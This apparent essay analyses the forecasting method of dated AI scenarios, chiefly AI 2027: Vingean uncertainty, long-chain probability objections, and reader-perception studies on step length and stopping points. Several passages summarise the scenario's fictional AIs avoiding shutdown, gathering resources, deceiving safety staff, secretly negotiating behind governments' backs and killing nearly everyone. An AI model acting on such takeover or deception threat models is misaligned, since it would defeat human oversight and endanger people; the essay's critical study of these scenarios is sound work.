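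Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied Campbell's point to the real future. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, which would then drive progress much faster than people had. He called this a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first because their job was to write specific stories about technology, and they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set unknowable events millions of years in the future. He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity.

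The barrier to forecasting that Vinge described comes after the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He gave a date range for the arrival itself, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. So a dated scenario can cover the years up to superintelligence without contradicting him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, separated a modest claim from a much bolder one in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He called Vinge's view the "event horizon" school. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after them is "absolutely unpredictable", and the argument for it goes like this:

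1. To know where Deep Blue (the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997) will move, you have to play chess at Deep Blue's level.
2. In the same way, to know what a superhuman intelligence will do, you have to be at least that smart.
3. No human is that smart, so no human can predict anything that happens after it arrives.

The strong claim is that a scenario can describe events only until AIs outthink people. In *AI 2027*, that happens by September 2027, when OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. In a long critique of the scenario, SE Gyges argues that a world with so many superhuman researchers is either past a singularity or too close to one for meaningful predictions. The scenario's two endings don't split until October, so anyone who accepts the strong claim would have to reject both.

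Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, so weaker players can't predict all of them. But they can predict that it will make legal moves and that they will lose. The chess example therefore doesn't show that we can predict nothing about a superintelligence. If that were true, we would also have no reason to expect a superintelligence to be dangerous, helpful, or anything else.

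Vinge himself didn't hold this view so strictly. His 1993 essay goes on to describe minds that exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows and can copy and merge parts of themselves. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed his ideas on the Extropians email list, Vinge joined in and reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and the second was that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He said he liked speculating about what came next, usually after admitting he had no business doing so, and he ranked several kinds of singularity by likelihood.

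The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's analysis, gave up at this point. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is a bit harsh, but "less understandable" is a matter of degree, so a writer can't use it to decide where to end a scenario.

### Knowing who wins but not how

We can often foresee a stronger mind's success without foreseeing its moves. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict different moves for each of them, since he would guess whatever move looks best to him in either case. But he does expect Kasparov to win their game, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong.

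He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he doesn't know. He can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict a single turn, and he would predict the same destination if the friend lived in another part of town. To make this prediction, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

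Arbital calls it "Vingean uncertainty" when we become less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their result. The entry explains this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you know so little chess that you give each one a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks a move at random, using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was bad, you probably missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

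This is a problem for anyone who writes a scenario forward, one step at a time. An author who lists what a superintelligence might do next and picks one item from the list is writing something closer to RandomBlue. Each move may look reasonable, but a human could think of all of them, and together they won't necessarily lead to a win. The author therefore needs some other reason to be confident that the AI would win.

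The chess comparison in the October 2027 note of *AI 2027* is more encouraging than it sounds, because we can usually predict who will win a game against a much better player. The scenario's introduction is gloomier, calling the whole project an "impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but with even less precedent. In a war between great powers, the winner may be as hard to predict as the battles. *AI 2027* still treats the attempt as worthwhile, for the same reason that the American military games out a conflict over Taiwan even though nobody expects the real war to follow the game.

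If we accept Vingean uncertainty, a scenario can still describe who ends up in control and roughly what they achieve. It can also include specific moves, as long as readers treat them as examples. In the slowdown ending, the secret bargain between the American and Chinese AIs would then show one way two very capable negotiators might get around their governments. Such negotiators might not actually choose a decoy treaty and special chips.

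### Whether the endpoint is easier than the path

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls" in *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the prediction in the book's title an easy call, but they consider the date when someone builds a superintelligence and the way it then kills everyone hard calls.

Critics have objected that this turns ordinary forecasting upside down, because we can usually predict next week better than next year. There are real exceptions, though. Take a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is

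(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about one in a quintillion

Chemists can likewise often predict the stable product of a reaction while the intermediate states are difficult even to observe. So a clear endpoint with an unclear path isn't suspicious in general.

But in these cases we have a separate reason to trust the endpoint. Physicists have measured the half-life, and Yudkowsky knows that his friend wants to get him to the airport. It's less clear what would justify the same trust in a prediction about superintelligence. In chess, one side's win is the other's loss, but a world with several AIs and billions of people might not divide into two sides. An AI might also have goals that don't conflict with human survival, or be too unlike an agent to want a particular future. *AI 2027* acknowledges that there is no consensus about which goals early AGIs would have, but gives Agent-4 a specific set of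 drives for the sake of the story.

Arbital's entry partly answers this by suggesting that we may know more about an agent's methods than about its goals. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. Similarly, an author who doesn't know what Agent-4 ultimately wants can have it avoid shutdown and gather resources, because those help with almost any goal. Most of what the AIs do in the race ending is of this kind. The killing in mid-2030 depends more on their goals. An AI that cared even slightly about keeping people alive might have gained the same power and then left them alone.

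Critics also rightly point out that an astronomer who can predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where it will be next month. A good theory of an endpoint should likewise predict at least something on the way there. A dated scenario is one way for people who are confident about the endpoint to meet that demand, so it would be strange to criticise them both for being vague about the path and for writing one down.

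The path is harder to write down than a game of chess, however. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Tic-tac-toe is at the easy extreme, because a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw, no matter how intelligent the opponent is. The real world is at the other extreme. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house and is shown a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't understand the sketch even after studying it, because they don't know the facts the machine relies on.

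A superintelligence might have many methods that rely on principles humans don't know, so it probably wouldn't use any takeover plan that a human author can describe. Such a plan can still be useful as a lower bound on what the AI could do. If the biological weapons and drones in the race ending would be enough, a smarter planner would have at least that option and perhaps better ones. For this purpose, the plan has to work but doesn't have to be the most likely one. A critic who shows that it would fail removes the lower bound, but doesn't show that the AI would lose.

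### Limits that apply to superintelligence too

Hal Finney argued in the 1998 discussion that even a huge gap in intelligence leaves some things predictable. People on the list often said that humans would understand posthumans about as well as insects understand humans. Finney replied that insects do rather well by their own standards. Butterflies avoid large animals, which sometimes saves them from people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for a long time. None of them understands human society, but their simple models capture the parts that matter to them.

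It's a nice argument, but natural selection shaped the insects' behaviour over many generations, and we only see the species that survived. Humanity would have to get its model of superintelligence roughly right without those trials. Still, Finney is right that being unable to understand a superintelligence's thoughts doesn't mean we can't predict anything it does.

Physics supplies some predictions that hold for any mind. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, in a series of posts that includes *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. With each bounce, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about 5. After 12 bounces it has grown by

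5¹² ≈ 244 million

which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than that, nobody can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces, however smart they are. An author can therefore rule out a plot in which an AI wins by working out years of chaotic events in advance. But this is a limit on prediction, and an AI may not need to predict something that it can control. It could watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce, or just pick it up.

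Economics may limit the speed of change. Hanson pointed out to Finney and colleagues that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become much faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney thought computers might have been too weak to matter yet. Hanson replied that even if total computing power determined growth, and kept increasing at its usual rate once it dominated the economy, the economy would double about every two years. That would be extraordinary, but a writer could still describe it under yearly headings, each covering only half a doubling.

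Yudkowsky had published a much faster model, in which computers take over the design of computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

In Yudkowsky's model, computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the doubling time of computer hardware had not responded to the tripling of the world's population since 1930. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the model as an illustration of feedback, not as a technical argument or a plausible timetable. Their dispute is mostly about how quickly the future becomes strange. Hanson expected the change to be quick, but thought economists could still analyse it.

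Hanson later took a similar approach in a whole book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that people learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI another way. He calls these copies "ems" and works out what their world would be like using mostly standard economics and physics. Because anyone can copy a good worker cheaply, wages fall to about what it costs to run an em. Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, the economy doubles every month or so, and dense cities need enormous amounts of cooling.

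Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can write in detail about a world run by artificial minds. It is a weaker counterexample to Vinge, who in 1993 had already distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed could substitute for a better mind, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" During the 1998 discussion, he said that the most conservative form of uploading (his word for moving human minds onto computers) gives only weak superhumanity. Ems, the uploaded minds in Hanson's book, have familiar human psychology by design, which is why Hanson can say so much about them.

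Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is superhuman in both its speed and the quality of its ideas. Its 200-fold speedup is smaller than a typical em's, and Hanson's methods should work better for the speed than for the quality.

They also work best when many agents compete. Competition lets an economist predict wages without knowing what anyone wants, because employers who overpay by a lot tend to lose out to those who don't. Once a single AI, or a pair that has made a deal, controls everything, no rival can punish it for wasting resources, so its goals matter much more. Both endings of *AI 2027* concentrate power this way, so economic reasoning is more useful for predicting the factories of 2028 than the AIs' plans after they have settled their conflict.

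*The Age of Em* also differs in form from a dated scenario. Hanson organises it by subject, not by year, and mostly describes how the em world works once it has settled down. He says the period may last only a year or two on the calendar, which would feel like one or two thousand years to a typical em, and he says little about what comes next. In effect, he has written one long time step with a stopping point. This form suits economics, which is good for predicting where competition leads but much less useful for predicting which firm will fail in a given month.

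### Long chains of events

Gyges objects that *AI 2027* depends on a long series of steps, and that if any one of them fails, the later ones become fantastically unlikely. This objection would hold even if an author could foresee events after superintelligence, and it applies to the months before superintelligence as well as the years after it.

Part of the objection is the multiplication that makes any complete story unlikely, and finer steps alone don't make it worse. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that events stay on the author's course for a year. If the author divides the year into months, and the risk of leaving the course is the same in each month given the months before it, then the probability for each month is

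0.5^(1/12) ≈ 0.944

Twelve of these multiply to 0.5. Weekly steps would have a probability of about 0.987 each, and 52 of them would again give 0.5. The table shows how much added claims lower the story's probability if each one is independent of the rest of the story.

| How the author tells the year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One yearly heading | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Twelve monthly headings with no new claims | 0.944¹² | 0.50 |
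| Twelve monthly headings, each with a new claim at 0.99 | 0.5 × 0.99¹² | 0.44 |
| Twelve monthly headings, each with a new claim at 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9¹² | 0.14 |
| One yearly heading with twelve new claims at 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9¹² | 0.14 |

The assumption of independence matters a lot. If the twelve claims at 0.9 were either all true or all false, say because they all followed from one election result, the year would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Many events in a good scenario are connected like this, so multiplying their probabilities makes the scenario look less likely than it is.

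A scenario is less likely to be right when it dates events to the month. The four milestones in *AI 2027*, from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, fall in March, August, November and December 2027. Suppose we knew that all four would happen in 2027, in that order and in different months, but had no idea which months. There are 495 ways to choose four months out of twelve, so the chance of getting all of them right would be 1 in 495, or 0.2%. The authors don't claim that precision, since they give a fivefold range for the pace.

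The rest of the objection is about dependence. A low probability for the whole story doesn't make its outcome unlikely, because other stories may lead to the same place. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that events have a 30% chance of following the route in the scenario, which leads to an AI takeover 80% of the time. If every other route leads there 50% of the time, the total is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

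If no other route leads to the outcome, its probability is only 0.24. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a given step is necessary or is just the one the scenario happens to include.

Several replies to Gyges try to show that particular steps aren't necessary. A defender of the scenario argued that even if a civil war destroyed every American AI company, the Chinese company would probably still automate its research and might still end up with its own version of Agent-4. He also expected the story to match reality once AIs reach the abilities it describes, even if that doesn't happen in January 2027. He thus treats the months as a sequence of events whose start date can move.

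Kokotajlo similarly guesses that, if current methods aren't enough, there is perhaps an 8% chance each year of a new idea that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. At that rate, the chance of at least one such breakthrough is 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34% over five years and 57% over ten. A failed step in 2027 would therefore delay the later ones without making them extremely unlikely.

*AI 2027* answers the objection by saying that its authors aren't particularly attached to this one scenario. They explored many other branches while writing it, and they invite critics to start a new branch from wherever the story first seems to go wrong. That's a good answer if the branches mostly lead to similar outcomes, but readers can't easily check this because the published story contains only two.

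The blog post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* suggests testing whether an argument needs all its details by compressing it until it fits on a T-shirt. If the short version still holds up, even if it sounds naive, the argument probably didn't need all the details to be true at once. *AI 2027* might become "AIs that do AI research will build AIs that nobody can supervise." This version omits the theft of Agent-2 and the October leak, and the argument still holds without them.

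Gyges also attacks the research speedup, which is part of the scenario's core claim. Gyges doubts that anyone knows how much a better coding model speeds up research, since it can't help much with choosing experiments or waiting for them to finish. Almost every branch needs this speedup to reach superintelligence quickly. Moving the story to China or postponing it to 2032 doesn't help if AIs never speed up research by much. I think this is the better half of the critique, because the story's conclusion depends almost entirely on the speedup, while most of its long, fragile-looking chain of incidents isn't needed.

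### Stopping, longer steps, or a warning

These arguments don't require an author to end a scenario when superintelligence arrives. Only the strong claim would, and neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky accepted it in practice. An author does have a good reason to stop if she can't say why one outcome is more likely than the others, perhaps because she has no idea what the AI would want. If she continued, she would be picking an ending and writing towards it. But she could run into this problem long before superintelligence, or well after it.

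If we can foresee a result but not the order of the moves, headings that cover a year or more fit what we know better than shorter ones. *The Age of Em* says a great deal about a period without narrating it month by month. In the example with four milestones, naming only a quarter for each would raise the chance of being right from 1 in 495 to 27 in 495, or about 5%. Naming only the year and the order would be certain to succeed, because the example assumes both.

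Using headings that cover longer periods doesn't help if the text underneath is just as specific, as it is when the race ending of "AI 2027" puts the killing in mid-2030. "AI 2027" needed to leave out that date or say that it was only there for the story.

Continuing in full detail with a warning is also reasonable, particularly if the aim is to find out whether a plan could work. *AI 2027* has two warnings that uncertainty is growing, one at the end of 2026 and one in October 2027, but they apply equally to everything that follows. Sorting the claims by confidence would help more. For July 2028, *AI 2027* could say that two superintelligences would probably be able to make a deal behind their governments' backs, that it is much less certain they would want to, and that the decoy treaty is made up.

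## How step length and stopping point affect readers' sense of speed

Readers form their own impression of how fast AI takes off in a scenario, however carefully its author labels the uncertain parts. The length of the time steps and the last date probably affect that impression. Researchers could test this by giving people versions of one scenario that differ only in step length and last date, but there doesn't seem to be any published experiment of this kind on readers of *AI 2027* or any other dated AI scenario. There doesn't seem to be any survey that asked them about takeoff before and after reading, either. The available evidence is indirect and may not apply to scenarios, because it comes from people who planned their savings, continued strings of numbers or listened to lists of words.

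### The nearest experiments

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date on which AI arrives. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth got no date. Shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for policies like a universal basic income, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The university's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry, perhaps because people found it more credible. (The release also has shorter timelines making people "slightly more anxious", which is hard to square with either statement.)

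A near date therefore doesn't automatically alarm people, and it may make the author somewhat less credible. But each group read about a single arrival year with no sequence of events, so the experiment didn't test the effect of dividing that year into more steps.

Field (2025) used a near-future scenario in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. The study randomly assigned each expert one of four texts, including an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and, as a baseline, a WIRED article that doesn't discuss AGI. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Before reading, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. This design can compare the overall effects of the texts, but it can't isolate the effect of pacing because the texts differ in author, argument and tone as well as in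 their dates.

The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller experiment. About half of its 42 participants first imagined being the American president during an AI crisis with China. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have raised these estimates, but with about 21 people per group, only a very large effect would have shown up reliably.

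Readers' prior knowledge may matter more than any detail of the text. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people estimated existential risk from AI before and after an event at Harvard. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points, although 54 people didn't change theirs. Familiarity with the subject made no clear difference to the estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew less tended to give higher ones.

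Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with stories in *The As-If Machine* (2026). Participants worked with an AI system to write about their own lives after a policy had failed, while a comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, writing made the issue feel closer than reading did. The difference was 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about the issue and 0.16 among the rest. If a scenario's pacing works the same way, it should matter most to readers with no prior idea of how fast AI research could go.

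The same experiments suggest that a future can feel closer without changing opinions much. Across all participants, writing increased the sense of closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for an attack on satellites. Its effect on policy views was 0.16 in one case and 0.54 in the other. A test of pacing would therefore need separate questions about how near the events feel, how fast they seem, and what the reader believes.

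Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take the invented trajectory in which takeoff runs from April to October 2032 and put the same sentences under yearly headings for one group and monthly headings for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, they would need about

n = 15.7 / d²

readers in each group. That is about 120 for a difference of 0.36, and a little over 600 for a difference of 0.16.

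### Days, months and years

Monthly headings show the reader a smaller unit of time. Lewis and Oyserman (2015), in *When Does the Future Begin?*, tested whether the unit alone changes how people think about the future. In two of their seven studies, people read about someone preparing for an event and guessed when it would happen. American adults put a friend's birthday party about 5 days away when answering in days, but about 32 days away when answering in months. They put a wedding 9 months away when answering in months, and 18 months away when answering in years.

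Part of this difference may come from rounding. Someone who thinks the party is next week can write "7 days", but in months the only convenient answers are zero and one. The average answer in months was almost exactly one month.

Readers of a dated scenario don't have to guess the date, so studies in which people knew it are more relevant. Some participants imagined a newborn who would start college in 18 years, and others read the same interval as 6,570 days. Similar versions were about retiring in 30 or 40 years. The people who read the interval in days planned to start saving four times sooner.

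But when Lewis and Oyserman asked another 400 people how far away college or retirement felt, the unit made no significant difference. This suggests that monthly headings won't make December 2027 feel nearer than a yearly one would, though they might make a reader more inclined to prepare for it. The researchers attribute that inclination to people feeling more connected to their future selves when time is given in days. That makes sense for someone saving for retirement, but it's less clear why it would apply to someone reading about a fictional AI company.

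The lack of an effect on distance ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people gave much the same ratings whether the event was 18, 30 or 40 years away. If 22 extra years barely changed the ratings, they might easily miss the effect of a unit. Scenario headings are also calendar dates, not countdowns. "March 2027" contains a month but doesn't tell the reader how many months away it is, so it may not work like "6,570 days".

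### More points on the curve

Shorter steps also give readers more points on a curve, which we might expect to help them see that growth is speeding up. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people grossly underestimate exponential growth when they see it in numbers or graphs. Only about a quarter of those who worked from numbers did as well as the statistical norm.

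In a follow-up study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra points made people's guesses worse. They gave 128 psychology students the start of a growing series and 20 seconds to guess a later value. One series grew from 3 to 148. Some students saw it as three numbers (3, 20, 148), some as five (3, 7, 20, 55, 148), and some as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148).

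When the numbers were said to cover five years, students who saw three of them gave answers about three times as high as students who saw seven. The table shows the typical answers for the series from 3 to 148, calculated from the lines the researchers fitted to all the groups.

| Numbers shown | Typical answer | Share of the correct value (about 8,100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 10% |
| 5 | 440 | 5% |
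| 7 | 320 | 4% |

All three answers are far too low, but the students who saw the fewest numbers came closest. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people estimate growth from the first few differences. With three numbers, the first increase is 17, while with seven it is 2. The fitted lines suggest that students who saw fewer numbers were more willing to write down a large number, but no more sensitive to the growth rate.

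Students gave similar answers for a series of five numbers whether it was labelled as covering three, five or seven years. If readers of a scenario behave the same way, adding entries will affect their impression of growth more than changing the dates on existing ones.

In *AI 2027*, a reader given every 2027 value of the AI R&D progress multiplier first sees it rise from 3 to 4, while a reader given only the January and September values sees a single jump from 3 to 50. On this evidence, monthly steps would make the growth look slower. However, the students had to guess what came next, while scenario readers usually see the next value. The effect should therefore be strongest at the stopping point, where readers have to continue the curve themselves.

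### Splitting a long task into parts

Some readers will compare a scenario's pace with their own guess at how long the work would take. People often allow more time for a task when they add up estimates of its parts than when they estimate it as a whole. Someone who reads "AI goes from coding to superintelligence in 2027" might think a year sounds about right. But if monthly entries describe the parts (automating the coding, teaching an AI research judgment, checking it for hidden goals, briefing the government), the same reader might estimate each one and get a total of several years, which would make the story's nine months look much too fast.

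It's uncertain how often this happens. *Backward planning*, a paper on how people predict completion times, describes the results of splitting up tasks as somewhat mixed. Kruger and Evans found that it reduced bias, but other researchers found that similar strategies didn't work. Splitting seems to help less when the task has few parts, the parts are easy, or the task is far in the future. Takeoff has many difficult parts, but most readers probably think of it as distant. People also know their own errands and essays much better than they know AI research, so their estimates for the parts of takeoff could be wrong in either direction.

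### Headings and remembered time

Monthly headings might also make a year feel longer. In *The role of segmentation in prospective and retrospective time estimation processes*, Zakay, Tsal and colleagues (1994) played 38 people a 155-second recording of 30 words, including the names of three famous Israeli politicians. One group heard the names at the start, while the other heard them spread through the list, dividing it into parts.

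Afterwards, the participants unexpectedly had to mark the length of the recording on a line. A 30-millimetre line stood for a 30-second silence they had heard earlier, so each millimetre represented one second. The average length marked was 132 mm with the names together and 218 mm with the names spread out. The same recording seemed 65% longer when it had more parts, although the two groups remembered about the same number of words.

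Another 52 people knew in advance that they would judge the interval's length, and reproduced it by pressing a button. They averaged 96 seconds with the names together and 95 with the names spread out. This experiment changed both the warning and the way of measuring, so Zakay and colleagues varied the two separately in a final experiment. Dividing the interval had a significant effect whenever the question was a surprise, and a nearly significant effect when people expected it but judged the length by comparison.

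Something similar happens with stories. In *Neural pattern change during encoding of a narrative predicts retrospective duration estimates*, people listened to a story and judged how much time had passed between pairs of clips that were all two minutes apart. Nine other listeners marked each point where they felt one event ended and another began. Intervals with more of these event boundaries tended to seem longer. The correlation was 0.49, so the boundaries account for about a quarter of the variation in average estimates between intervals. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective duration judgments of naturalistic events depend on memories of event boundaries*, link the effect to the boundaries people remember, so a heading the reader has forgotten may not make the period seem longer.

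If monthly headings work as event boundaries, a year with twelve entries should feel longer in retrospect than a year with one. The same events would seem to be spread over more time, so takeoff would seem slower.

One problem with applying this to scenarios is that the direction of the effect depends on how researchers ask. *Distortions of space and time in and around objects and events* describes how Bangert and colleagues showed people films of everyday events. A boundary made an interval seem shorter when viewers compared it with a fixed duration in memory, but longer when they judged whether a tone was closer in time to an earlier or a later tone.

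The bigger problem is that these experiments measure time people spend listening or watching. A reader spends minutes reading about 2027 and already knows how long a year is. *Beyond lifespan and healthspan* proposes that people remember months and years with few distinct experiences as shorter, but this is a theory, and it concerns people's own lives.

Reading time might also affect the sense of speed. At 250 words a minute, the story text of *AI 2027* takes about 8 minutes to read for the 20 months before 2027, 26 minutes for 2027, and 6 minutes for the three years afterwards. The reader moves through the calendar most slowly while AI research is speeding up, which could make 2027 feel either long or eventful.

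A rough way to combine these effects is to treat felt speed as the amount of change a reader notices divided by how long the period feels. Suppose monthly headings make 2027 feel 1.65 times as long, borrowing the ratio from the word lists. If they also make the reader notice twice as much change, felt speed goes up:

2 / 1.65 ≈ 1.21, or 21% faster

If they make the reader notice only 30% more change, it goes down:

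1.3 / 1.65 ≈ 0.79, or 21% slower

We can't tell from any of the experiments which case is closer to the truth, so we don't know whether monthly headings make takeoff seem faster or slower overall.

### The same year told twice

Here is the year 2027 from the race ending of *AI 2027*, told as a single yearly entry.

> 2027
>
> OpenBrain has an AI that is almost as good as the best human research engineers. Chinese spies steal it. OpenBrain builds an AI that can replace its coders, then another that can replace its researchers. Safety staff suspect the newest model of working against the company, the news leaks, and a committee votes to keep using the model. The President turns down a treaty with China. AI is now better than every human at every cognitive task.

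The monthly version has the same sentences in the same order.

In one scenario, OpenBrain has an AI in January 2027 that is almost as good as the best human research engineers. Chinese spies steal it in February. OpenBrain builds an AI that can replace its coders in March and another that can replace its researchers in August. In October, safety staff suspect the newest model of working against the company, the news leaks, and a committee votes to keep using it. The President turns down a treaty with China in November. By December, AI is better than every human at every cognitive task.

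In the yearly version, only a few lines separate an AI that is a good engineer from a superintelligence that beats everyone at everything, so the progress reads like one huge leap. Yearly steps also leave the length of takeoff almost entirely open. The AI engineer might arrive in January and superintelligence in December, or both might arrive in the same week of November.

In the monthly version, the reader can see that superintelligence arrives nine months after the coder. Each entry contains only one development, and most follow fairly naturally from the entry before. A reader who rejects the yearly version as absurd might accept every step of the monthly one. That could be a reason to write in months, but it could also lead readers to accept a sequence too easily, since seven steps that are each plausible can still be unlikely to all happen in one year.

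The choice of months also affects how fast takeoff seems. This version jumps from March to August, so the early part of takeoff looks slow and the last three entries follow in quick succession. In the full scenario, April is mostly about the safety team's attempts to give Agent-3 the right goals, after which nobody is sure whether it has become more honest or just better at lying. May is mostly about officials and security clearances. If those entries were included, readers would see two months without a new model, and takeoff might seem even slower, although its length would be the same.

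I think the monthly version shows more accurately how the authors imagine takeoff, although its headings hide how unsure they are about the pace.

### Reading to 2026 or to 2030

The effect of the stopping point is easier to predict, because an earlier ending removes events as well as headings. If *AI 2027* stopped at the end of 2026, its last entry would be "AI Takes Some Jobs". In that entry, OpenBrain releases a model that costs a tenth as much as the one before. The stock market has risen 30% in a year, junior programmers are struggling to find work, and people who can manage teams of AIs are doing very well. Ten thousand people protest in Washington. The public agrees that AI is the next big thing but not on whether it's bigger than smartphones.

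If the story stopped there, it would be about an important technology that spreads over a year and a half, creating some jobs and destroying others. The plot would not require a reader to expect superintelligence within a year or human extinction within four. The table shows what a reader of the race ending would know if they stopped at different dates.

| Last entry read | Latest major development | What the reader knows about takeoff |
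|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | A cheaper model, a stock market boom, a protest | Nothing |
| March 2027 | An AI that replaces the best coders | It has begun |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | It took nine months |
| 2029 | A booming robot economy | It took nine months, and life seems good |
| 2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone | It took nine months, and a takeover followed |

Readers who stop in 2029 have already seen the whole takeoff, but they might still think it went well. The 2030 ending changes how readers see the previous two years, because the prosperity turns out to have been part of the AI's preparations. The takeover then seems abrupt, although more than two and a half years have passed since superintelligence arrived. Readers therefore need different parts of the story to judge how fast the takeoff was and how abrupt the takeover was.

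Careful readers who stopped at the end of 2026 couldn't fill in the rest by following the trend. Up to that point, the story gives only one value for the AI R&D progress multiplier, 1.5 in early 2026. The January 2027 entry adds that the latest version of that year's model could double the pace. Even if readers had both numbers and correctly assumed exponential growth, an increase from 1.5 to 2 over about nine months would take them to

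2 × (2 / 1.5) ≈ 2.7

by September 2027. The story has 50. The students in Leiden went wrong because they underestimated a steady growth rate, but here the growth rate itself increases after the cut, so good arithmetic wouldn't help.

An editor would have to cut more than the later entries to get this effect. The introduction predicts that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, and a box at the end of 2026 predicts that AIs will surpass all humans during 2027. Anyone who reads that box knows roughly what is coming, whatever the last entry covers.

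Kokotajlo complained that readers of *What 2026 looks like* missed where the story was heading. This is some evidence that the stopping point matters, but it is only one author's impression. Nobody gave a similar group of readers the unfinished 2027 chapter, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds about the earlier years or stopped believing the story.

### How readers took the dates

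The year in the title has caused more confusion than the monthly headings. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, *AI 2027* added a note to its introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the team says that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, and that the year in the title was their mode, not their median.

AI 2027 had already revised its forecast in July 2025, with a note that updates had pushed the median back by a year and a half. A December note corrected a graph and mentioned that Lifland's median had been 2030. But both notes are in a box in the March 2027 section, where people who read only the title and opening won't see them. That may be why the page also needed a correction at the top.

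All three notes are about when advanced AI arrives. The scenario has always included the fivefold range for the pace of 2027, but the range appears after the entry for late 2026. Someone who reads only the introduction will therefore learn that the arrival date is uncertain, but not that the length of takeoff is also uncertain.

Some prominent readers didn't take the date literally. In a recommendation in the introduction, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes the scenario as a prediction of how AI could transform the world "in just a few years", but he doesn't name a year. He adds that nobody has a crystal ball, and values this kind of writing for the questions it raises and the risks it illustrates.

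The press has often reduced the scenario to one or two dates, as in the Irish Examiner's headline about a delay to humanity's destruction. Rodriguez's summary gives AGI by 2027 and a takeover by 2030, which could make readers think takeoff lasts three years, although most of that time comes after superintelligence.

Critics and defenders have also addressed different aspects of pacing. Gyges doubts that better coding models will speed up research enough, which is an objection to the speed of takeoff. The defender who replied that the events could start later than January 2027 was mostly answering an objection to the date. Alexander's description of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" is also ambiguous, because a scenario can be fast by starting early, by moving quickly once it starts, or both.

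### Arrival date and takeoff speed

Three lengths of time are easy to confuse in the race ending.

| Length of time | From and to | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Time until takeoff begins | Publication in April 2025 to the AI coder in March 2027 | 23 months |
| Takeoff | The AI coder to superintelligence in December 2027 | 9 months |
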